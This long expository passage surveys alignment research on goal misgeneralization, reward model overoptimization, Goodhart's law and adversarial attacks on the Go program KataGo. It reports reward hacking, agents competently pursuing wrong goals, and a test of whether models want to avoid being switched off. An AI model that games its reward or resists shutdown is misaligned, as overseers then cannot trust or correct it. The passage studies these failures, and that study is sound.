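*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that fails in both ways. It moves through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and has to visit several colored spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the route after the bot disappeared.

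When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a breakdown. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed this partner around the obstacles as skillfully as before and kept losing reward. It scored far worse than an agent that moves at random, which usually scores 0 or 1.

"Follow the partner" meets the criteria for a heuristic. It ignores relevant information, namely the agent's past rewards, which were in its input and showed that the route was wrong. It fit the training environment, where the partner was always right, and it failed when that changed.

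"Goal" here describes behavior. Shah and colleagues consider behavior consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well in the new setting without further training. A failure is goal misgeneralization if the system had the skills to achieve the intended goal in that setting but its behavior fits a different goal. The system need not represent any goal internally, so a simple rule can misgeneralize in this sense, just as take-the-best can match a maximizer's choices.

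### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by touching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many varied levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right had always led to the coin in training, and the agents had learned to go right and ignore the coin.

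We cannot tell from the score alone whether an agent has broken down or is pursuing the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, in which the agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of the test levels. But an agent that ignores the coin can still touch it by accident on the way, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The 3.6-point difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any pursuit of the coin.

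"Go right" and "head for the wall at the end of the level" would have produced identical behavior in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues separated the two rules by making the wall permeable, much as psychologists choose test items on which rival strategies give different answers. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had therefore learned a proxy for the coin, and the actor had learned a proxy for that proxy. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

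They also propose a way to tell the two failures apart by comparing two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. Either it is an agent heading for some goal R, or it is a "device" that runs some policy d without a goal:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) P(R)

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) P(d)

A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low but the policy's behavior is more probable for an agent than for a device. Researchers tested this definition in a small grid world. One policy went to where the goal had been in training, and its path was about eight million times as probable for an agent as for a device. Another policy had memorized its moves and got stuck when the starting point changed, and the method gave it only a 7 percent chance of being an agent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in most studies researchers have to infer the goal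 from behavior.

### What 108 maze agents preferred

The coin experiment shows that agents can learn a wrong goal, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted which one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this question with agents that saw pictures of small mazes. Each agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on a single object. Another 96 trained on one object and then on a second, with 3 million steps in each stage.

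Brown and Young then placed each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects. They tested all 276 pairs of objects that can be made from four colors and six shapes, with 100 episodes per pair. One of the colors and two of the shapes had never been part of a goal. Training had not rewarded any particular choice between two unfamiliar objects, so the agents might have chosen erratically.

To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings. The probability that an agent chooses A over B is then

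P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

If A scores 200 points more than B, the agent should choose A over B 76 percent of the time. If B also scores 200 points more than C, the agent should choose A over C 91 percent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, so checking whether scores fit the agent's choices tests a probabilistic version of transitivity.

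Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. This figure covers nearly 300 agents because it also includes agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It excludes near-ties, meaning preferences weaker than 10 percentage points.

The agents also often reached neither object within the 200-step episode. Brown and Young give no overall rate, but they included "neither" as a competitor in the scoring, and objects on average scored below it, so agents typically did not pursue most objects. This is not necessarily a breakdown, since an agent has no reason to approach objects that do not resemble its goal. But it limits what we can conclude from the 89.73 percent, because an agent could wander in most episodes and still have a consistent preference in the rest.

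Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than color did. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest. But the result depends on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. A prediction therefore has to take into account how easily a network picks up each feature.

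Preferences from the first training stage often persisted after the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent that trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent that trained only on the red cross.

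### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's model of these effects closely resembles a theory of animal learning, the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972. According to this theory, animals learn about the cues in front of them only to the extent that the outcome surprises them:

change in a cue's value = learning rate × (outcome − total value of all cues present).

Suppose a dog has learned that a bell predicts food. If a light then comes on whenever the bell rings, the dog learns little about the light, because the bell already predicts the food. Psychologists call this blocking.

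The new method, latent policy gradients, gives each color and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Simulated training on a goal changes these values until the goal's total reaches a ceiling, which Brown and Young estimated from their data at 1.43. Let v be the list of current feature values, and let φ mark the two features of the goal. After training, the values are approximately

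v + (1.43 − φ·v) · Mφ / (φ·Mφ).

φ·v is the goal's current value, so the bracket is the gap that training still has to close, like the surprise in the Rescorla–Wagner model. The matrix M determines how the features share that gap. Its diagonal contains each feature's salience (8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds). The other entries let training on one feature raise or lower the value of another.

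The full model starts slightly below zero. With a start at exactly zero, the published estimates give these values:

| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The first two rows reproduce the preference for crosses over red and for red over diamonds. The third row shows blocking. Red already provides part of the value of the red cross, so the value of crosses rises only to 0.36, compared with 0.97 without the first stage. The value of diamonds hardly falls because the second stage contained no diamonds.

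The model uses one set of 57 estimated parameters for all 298 agents, each of which has a network with 4.8 million weights. Its average mismatch with the observed choices was 0.151, on a scale where 0 is perfect and assigning equal probability to every outcome gives 0.368. The mismatch rose to 0.204 when the model ignored the first training stage, but only to 0.153 when it included both stages and ignored their order. Overall, including the first stage improved the predictions much more than accounting for the order did. The model also predicted the two-stage agents fairly well when Brown and Young estimated its parameters from single-stage agents alone.

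These results come from one network design, one training algorithm and very simple mazes, with one training run per agent. They still suggest that wrong goals can be predictable, and that developers may need to know a system's whole training history to predict them. Large language models also go through several stages of training, but nobody has shown that their preferences add up so simply.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

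The agents in these experiments tended to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of language models are equally consistent. They ran each model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into squared bias and variance. Here variance measures how much the answers differ between runs. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

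error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

For example, suppose that a model answers a question ten times and that A is the right answer out of four. One version of the measure represents each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, and then uses squared distances:

| Answers in ten runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
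| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the second row, the average answer is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so the squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Each wrong run has an error of 2, so the average error is 1.2 and the variance is the remaining 0.48. The third row has as many wrong answers, but they are more scattered, so incoherence is higher. Incoherence is highest in the last row, where the model is nearly always right.

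The variance behind less-is-more effects comes from differences between training samples. Hägele and colleagues keep the model fixed, so their variance comes from chance in how it generates an answer and, on some tasks, from the examples in the prompt. A regression trained on a small sample has high variance of the first kind but none of the second, because once trained it always gives the same answer to the same question. We therefore can't infer from the low variance of heuristics in the contests with regression whether an AI system that uses heuristics will make consistent errors.

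The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all language models from 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions such as whether the model would want to avoid being switched off. Across these tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Hard questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this result. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared the longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate but much more incoherent. By contrast, giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

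The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. They tended to be more incoherent on the hardest questions, but this trend was noisy, and the Llama 3 models did not show it. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger transformers reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point before they could reach it reliably.

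Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry that training can instill badly chosen goals, and argue that reward hacking therefore deserves relatively more attention.

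### Does incoherence measure the pursuit of goals?

Critics strongly object that the paper's ratio does not show how often or how badly a model fails. A model with tiny errors counts as highly incoherent if most of its error comes from variance, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. A skilled player who randomizes, as the best strategy in some games requires, could also look incoherent. On this view, the measure has little to do with whether a system can pursue a goal throughout a task.

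The ten-run example supports the objection. In the last row, the incoherence would be 90 percent whether the single wrong answer was a slip or a deliberate step toward some other goal. The problem is worse for the programming tasks, where the researchers record only whether the model's code passes each test. If the code passes a test in a fraction p of the runs, the error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The incoherence for that test is therefore p, the pass rate, even if every failed run contains the same fault.

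Critics also argue that the experiments do not establish the conclusion. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model produces it. Comparing long and short runs on the same question does not rule this out. The small transformers' errors reflect a lack of ability rather than a tendency to pursue another goal. Critics add that in most comparisons by size, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew.

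One author conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it to make clear that the measure concerns only the composition of errors. But the author defended the paper itself, arguing that a system secretly working toward its own ends would make consistent errors, which the measure would count as bias. If errors come mostly from variance, the author argued, any unintended goals will differ between runs and over time, which makes them less dangerous. The author added that AI companies work hard to reduce errors overall, but not to change the balance between bias and variance. The author also expects measured trends to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

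The reply is right about a system that pursues its own ends during the tests, but it does not cover one whose goal differs from the intended goal only in situations the tests leave out. The CoinRun agents would have passed any number of tests with the coin at the right-hand end. Similarly, a science question gives a model little to aim for besides the right answer, so scattered errors on such questions are weak evidence of what it would do when two goals conflict. The study does show that when these models fail on long tasks, another attempt often turns out differently.

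### Which failure to expect and which to fear

The kind of failure depends largely on what varied in training. Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since otherwise an agent may memorize sequences of moves and break down in new situations. Second, some proxy must coincide with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. CoinRun met both conditions, because the levels varied widely but the position of the coin did not. Many real applications probably meet them too, because developers want robust skills but cannot vary everything.

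Agents are more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good rule. When keys became plentiful, the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

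A few counterexamples in training can help a lot. When 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the CoinRun agents were much more likely to pursue the coin. But developers have to know which counterexamples to include. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange social events before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants after its user starts to prefer video calls.

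A system can also change its own environment by succeeding. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always faced monsters during training. In longer episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when they could have collected more apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period without monsters and did not make this mistake.

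A system is more likely to break down when a change disrupts the skills themselves, as the upside-down view did, or when small errors accumulate over a long task without correction. Repetition can reduce such inconsistent errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. Averaging is little help when actions can't be undone, and it doesn't correct a wrong goal that every copy shares, since ten copies of the CoinRun agent would all run past the coin.

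Goal misgeneralization is the more dangerous failure, because a system that competently pursues a wrong goal can use all its skills to reach harmful outcomes, while a system that has broken down has no tendency to seek them out. Misgeneralization can still be harmless. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which it had to request two unknown numbers before doing a calculation. When they then gave it 6 + 2 to evaluate, it output "What's 6?" And a breakdown can be very serious if the system is running something like a power plant.

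Greater capability can make this worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world should make breakdowns rarer, but it also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal if its model of what is rewarding is biased.

Even a simple rule can lead a system to pursue the wrong goal with considerable skill, which is less safe than breaking down. Agents that learned "go right" and "follow the partner" did this, though these are about as simple as rules can be. How serious a heuristic's mistakes are depends on what the rest of the system can do while following it.

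## Do heuristic policies avoid the harms of extreme optimization?

A measure that tracks what people want in ordinary conditions often stops tracking it when optimized to an extreme. A policy made of heuristics might never optimize that far, so it might do little harm even if it was trained on a flawed measure.

### Four ways a measure can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy (the thing measured) can diverge from the goal it stands for.

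Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall players who are not very good. Suppose that the proxy M is the goal G plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves centered on zero. The expected true value of an option with proxy score m is then

E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

If the true value and the error have equal variances, an option is worth on average half of what its score suggests. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so choosing by the proxy keeps helping. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, true value tends to fall as the score rises among the highest-scoring options.

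Extremal Goodhart is a form of distribution shift caused by selection itself, which pushes the proxy into a region where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Another is a change in the underlying process. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than higher up, so even a perfect model of the lower air fails above it.

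Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law as mistakes of over-optimization that should be avoidable. A policy that does not optimize might avoid them even if no one takes precautions.

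### The case for policies that do not search

Heuristic policies might avoid these harms because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests, typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimizing too hard produces outputs outside the typical range. If harmful extremes are rare among the available options, a policy that responds to familiar cues will seldom reach them because it does not search for them.

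Shard theory describes how training could produce such a policy. In a podcast interview (AXRP, 2023), Quintin Pope, one of the theory's leading researchers, was asked whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimize one coherent utility function or have a mishmash of desires that different contexts activate. Shard theorists expect something closer to the second.

Their argument starts from what reward does in training. Suppose a robot receives reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as "if there is trash ahead, pick it up". This rule doesn't refer to reward, so if the robot later finds a button that delivers reward, nothing in the rule makes it press the button. A robot that can plan might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and the room would stay dirty.

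Selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward in training. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people want food and company, and many choose not to have children. A system with many such desires may also be hard to push into extreme behavior, because a plan that pursues one desire without limit will usually conflict with others.

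The argument applies mainly to training methods that adjust a policy directly, and is weaker for systems that search through plans when they act. One proponent has conceded that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training might strengthen thoughts about reward.

A mathematical result seems to support the optimists. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes with one that knows its environment perfectly but maximizes an unrelated objective. The first is useless but harmless. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. The second may rearrange the world disastrously. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the two agents' performance levels. *A Definition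 of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) interprets catastrophe as an AI undoing benefits of past human activity.

For an agent that maximizes a fixed proxy to stay above the threshold V†, they prove that the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true objective. Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of true value when the agent maximizes an unrelated objective, and D measures in bits how far apart two probabilities are. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for V̄ + σ̄/2 and a p of one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A designer could supply that much. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far beyond reach because they assume that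 safe outcomes are extremely rare. Their theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of others.

Under these conditions, simple or random behavior is safe and the danger comes from competence. But the proof of safety covers only policies that contain no information about the environment, and a trained policy contains a lot, even if it consists entirely of heuristics. For example, the agents that ran past the coin had learned to get around obstacles. The theorem therefore supports the fear of maximizers but does not show that learned heuristics are safe.

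### A proxy that works up to ten

A small example shows what the absence of search can and cannot do. Suppose that every option has a proxy score x between 0 and 100. Its true value is x for scores up to 10 and 20 − x for higher scores, so an option that scores 8 is worth 8, and one that scores 100 is worth −80. In training, the options that bear a familiar cue have scores spread evenly from 6 to 10. After a shift, options with the same cue are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The table gives the average true value that each policy obtains:

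| Policy | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Search all options for the highest score | −80 | −80 |
| Take any option with the cue | 8 | −31 |
| Take the highest-scoring of 16 options with the cue | 9.8 | −74 |
| Take the first option with the cue that scores at least 6 | 8 | −33 |
| Take the first option with the cue that scores from 6 to 10 | 8 | 8 |

Before the shift, the optimists are right, because the maximizer picks the worst option while the cue rule stays within the range where the proxy works. After the shift, the cue rule does serious harm even though it does no search, but less than half as much as the maximizer does.

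Selection removes most of this remaining advantage. Choosing the best of 16 options raises the average value from 8 to 9.8 before the shift, but lowers it from −31 to −74 afterward. A developer who tested only in the original environment would therefore have good reason to select this way. Further training on the proxy has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring choices more likely.

The fourth policy, a satisficer, does no better than the plain cue rule after the shift because it sets a minimum score but no maximum. Adding a maximum keeps its choices moderate, but it then rejects 24 of every 25 options on average. Training may not favor learning the maximum, since "at least 6" and "from 6 to 10" lead to identical choices when no familiar option scores above 10. Take-the-best also has no maximum. When its first cue is a number, it prefers the option with the higher value, so using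 it to compare a long list of options will select the most extreme one.

The example also assumes a fixed cue rule, but in practice training selects the rule by its score. If the training options had included scores up to 30, training would have favored rules that choose options near 30, which are worth about −10. The finished policy would then choose harmful options without searching for them, because the search happened during training.

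How much harm these policies do depends on the shape of the true value. If it leveled off at 10 instead of falling, none of them would do any harm.

### Selecting answers with a reward model

Researchers can test the effects of selection directly in language models. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then use its predictions to improve a language model's answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures the effects of optimizing too strongly for these predictions.

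Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the "true" score instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they had the language model write n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to produce answers with higher proxy scores.

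They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of answers departs from the original one. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Both curves rise and then fall. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the most Gao and colleagues tried, it would fall to 0.66. They formulated the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for larger numbers.

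Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart would have slowed the true score's rise but not reversed it. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Selection then favors answers so long that the rule fails.

In best-of-n sampling, the language model does not use the proxy and its weights do not change, so selecting among its outputs by proxy score is enough to cause the decline in true score. The true score also fell after reinforcement learning, even though the trained policy generates its answer without comparing alternatives by proxy score. Trained policies may not aim at reward, as some claim, but a policy can reach harmful extremes without doing so.

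The experiments also give some reason for optimism, because the more capable policy did not overoptimize faster. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. However, the researchers tried only two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They also observed falls in score, not catastrophes.

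Some methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Less capable models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization.

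More preference data allows more optimization, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of true reward. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40 percent if p is 1. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt, the highest true reward grew roughly as the theory predicts. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fit almost as well as its square root. The theory limits how much developers can gain, but does not predict how far the true score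 falls if they go on optimizing.

Developers can therefore benefit from a flawed proxy if they stop optimizing it in time. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information about the true objective will still improve on uninformed behavior if optimization is weak enough. The proof doesn't establish how weak it must be, and finding the right stopping point requires a measure of true value other than the proxy. Collecting new human judgments as the policy changes should also help, because these judgments cover the unusual answers the policy has begun to give.

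### Eggs that are too big

Animals can prefer extremes without planning or outside selection. The biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that an oystercatcher would try to sit on an artificial egg much larger than its own. Herring gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call objects like the large egg and the banded rod supernormal stimuli, and the insects that lay their eggs on roads are also responding to one.

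A rule like "prefer the larger egg" works as long as no egg is too large. Oystercatchers do not normally encounter giant eggs, so they faced little selection pressure to evolve an upper limit on the preferred size. A learned rule such as "longer answers are better" also lacks an upper limit.

The oystercatcher made its mistake because an experimenter gave it a giant egg, which the bird does not produce itself. An animal's environment limits how extreme its choices can be. This protection is weaker for an AI system that can create new options, for example by writing software, and for any system that meets people who want to exploit it.

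### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a program that plays Go far better than any human. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search then explores how the game might continue. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponents could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

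The first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers patched KataGo to prevent early passing, this opponent lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second opponent against the patched program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, often until one move before the capture.

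Both opponents beat KataGo by finding positions that it misjudged. They are not better Go players than KataGo, since both lose to human amateurs. A human expert learned the ring trick from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but did not solve the problem:

| Search steps per move | Games won by the second opponent |
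|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

This result complicates the case for policies that do not search, because KataGo lost every game when it played without search. Search is dangerous when it finds extreme values of a flawed proxy. Here the proxy was the network's quick evaluation of a position, and looking further ahead corrected some of the errors in that evaluation.

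KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original opponent then almost stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 percent of games against one of the defended networks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others:

- KataGo continued to train on ring positions. A new opponent still won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Another opponent beat an earlier version with a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones.
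- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final attacker won 42 percent of games at 65,536 steps. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent at 512 steps.
- They replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. It also lost to ring attacks.

The successful attacks were mostly variants of the ring trick. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but the networks seem to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea. Similarly, training BERT on the challenge set replaced one shortcut with another.

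Nobody has shown that KataGo's judgment of rings is a heuristic in the strict sense, because nobody knows what information the network ignores. The case shows that excellent play against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of how a fixed policy will do against someone who studies it. Random tests can also miss weaknesses that an adversary would find. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the moves available to agents that had learned poker and other games by self-play. Within one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531.

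### Are simple rules harder to game?

If people can exploit a policy as complicated as KataGo's, a simple rule might be safer. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, made a similar case for bank regulation in a speech named after a dog's ability to catch a frisbee without knowing any physics. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that regulation had become too complex.

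Regulators require banks to hold capital, which absorbs losses. The leverage ratio, the simplest measure, divides capital by total assets. Risk-based ratios first multiply each asset by a weight meant to reflect its risk. According to Kwak's (2012) account of the speech, the leverage ratio helped predict which banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006 would fail in the financial crisis, but risk-based ratios did not. The leverage ratio lost its advantage in a much larger sample of smaller American banks, then regained it when the models learned from only part of that sample. This fits the earlier finding that simple rules do best when data are scarce.

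Another explanation, from Kwak, is that banks are good at gaming the rules and a more complicated system gives them more opportunities. But banks can game simple rules too. A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4 percent, whether it holds safe government bonds or risky loans. It can swap bonds for loans to seek higher profits without changing the ratio. This is the simple rule's one large loophole, and everyone can see it. Under a risk-based rule, the swap would require more capital, so the bank would have to look for assets whose weights understate their risk. The risk-based rule has many of these smaller loopholes, which regulators may not notice.

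The data from 2006 cannot show which is worse. Few regulators outside North America imposed a leverage ratio then, while risk-based requirements were common, so many banks had a reason to game the risk-based ratio but not the leverage ratio. Goodhart's law would predict that the leverage ratio was more informative partly because it was not yet a target, and that it would become less informative once regulators made it one.

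Haldane wanted to combine simple rules with other measures. Rehm reports in *U.K.'s Haldane* that Haldane offered banks simpler rules and less intrusive oversight in exchange for structural reform. An interviewer at the Atlanta Fed's *2013 Financial Markets Conference* (2013) summed up Haldane's ideal system as some simple rules with a fair amount of discretion for regulators. Discretion makes gaming harder because banks can't be sure how a regulator will respond. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial models, the other party chooses its strategy after seeing the regulator's measure.

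A deployed network with fixed weights has no such discretion. Anyone who can run a copy can try inputs until one works, as KataGo's attackers did, so complexity alone offers little protection. The difficulty of faking the rule's cues matters more. A loan applicant can easily add a sentence to an application but would find it much harder to fake a long record of repayments. A heuristic that relies on the repayment record could therefore be simple and hard to game. But if a heuristic that relies on the sentence has predicted repayment equally well, training on past applications will not favor the one that uses the record.

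## Do heuristics survive as networks and training grow?

A heuristic that causes errors in a small network may disappear if the network is larger, trains for longer, or trains on more varied data. These three kinds of growth should be considered separately because a heuristic may survive one but not another.

Larger networks and more training can also change a heuristic in different ways. The CoinRun agents, for example, learned to go right and ignore the coin. More training might refine this rule, perhaps by adding an exception for coins visible on the left. It might replace the rule with a general procedure that finds a route to the coin wherever it is. Or it might make the rule part of a search, in which the agent compares several routes and picks the one that ends farthest to the right. The agent would then be better at reaching the far right, even when the coin is elsewhere.

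Programmers have long built such combinations by hand. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this method heuristic planning. The program looks a few moves ahead and uses a rule of thumb to judge each position it could reach.

### Larger networks

Early evidence suggested that shortcuts get worse as networks grow. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of different widths to recognize blond hair in photos of celebrities. Gender was a useful cue because blond men were rare. The researchers weighted rare groups more heavily in training so that every group counted equally. On new photos, the narrowest network got 25.6 percent of its worst group wrong. Wide networks got more than 60 percent of theirs wrong, even though they were more accurate on average.

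Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a network has to memorize. A small network can't memorize the exceptions to the shortcut, so it has to learn a rule that also works for them. A large one can use the shortcut for most examples and memorize the rest. In one of their simulations, the shortcut was right for 2,700 of 3,000 examples, which left 300 to memorize. The correct feature was noisy, and even the best rule based on it would misclassify about 16 percent, or some 480 examples, so the shortcut required less memorizing. When the shortcut was right only half the time, large networks did better than small ones on the worst group.

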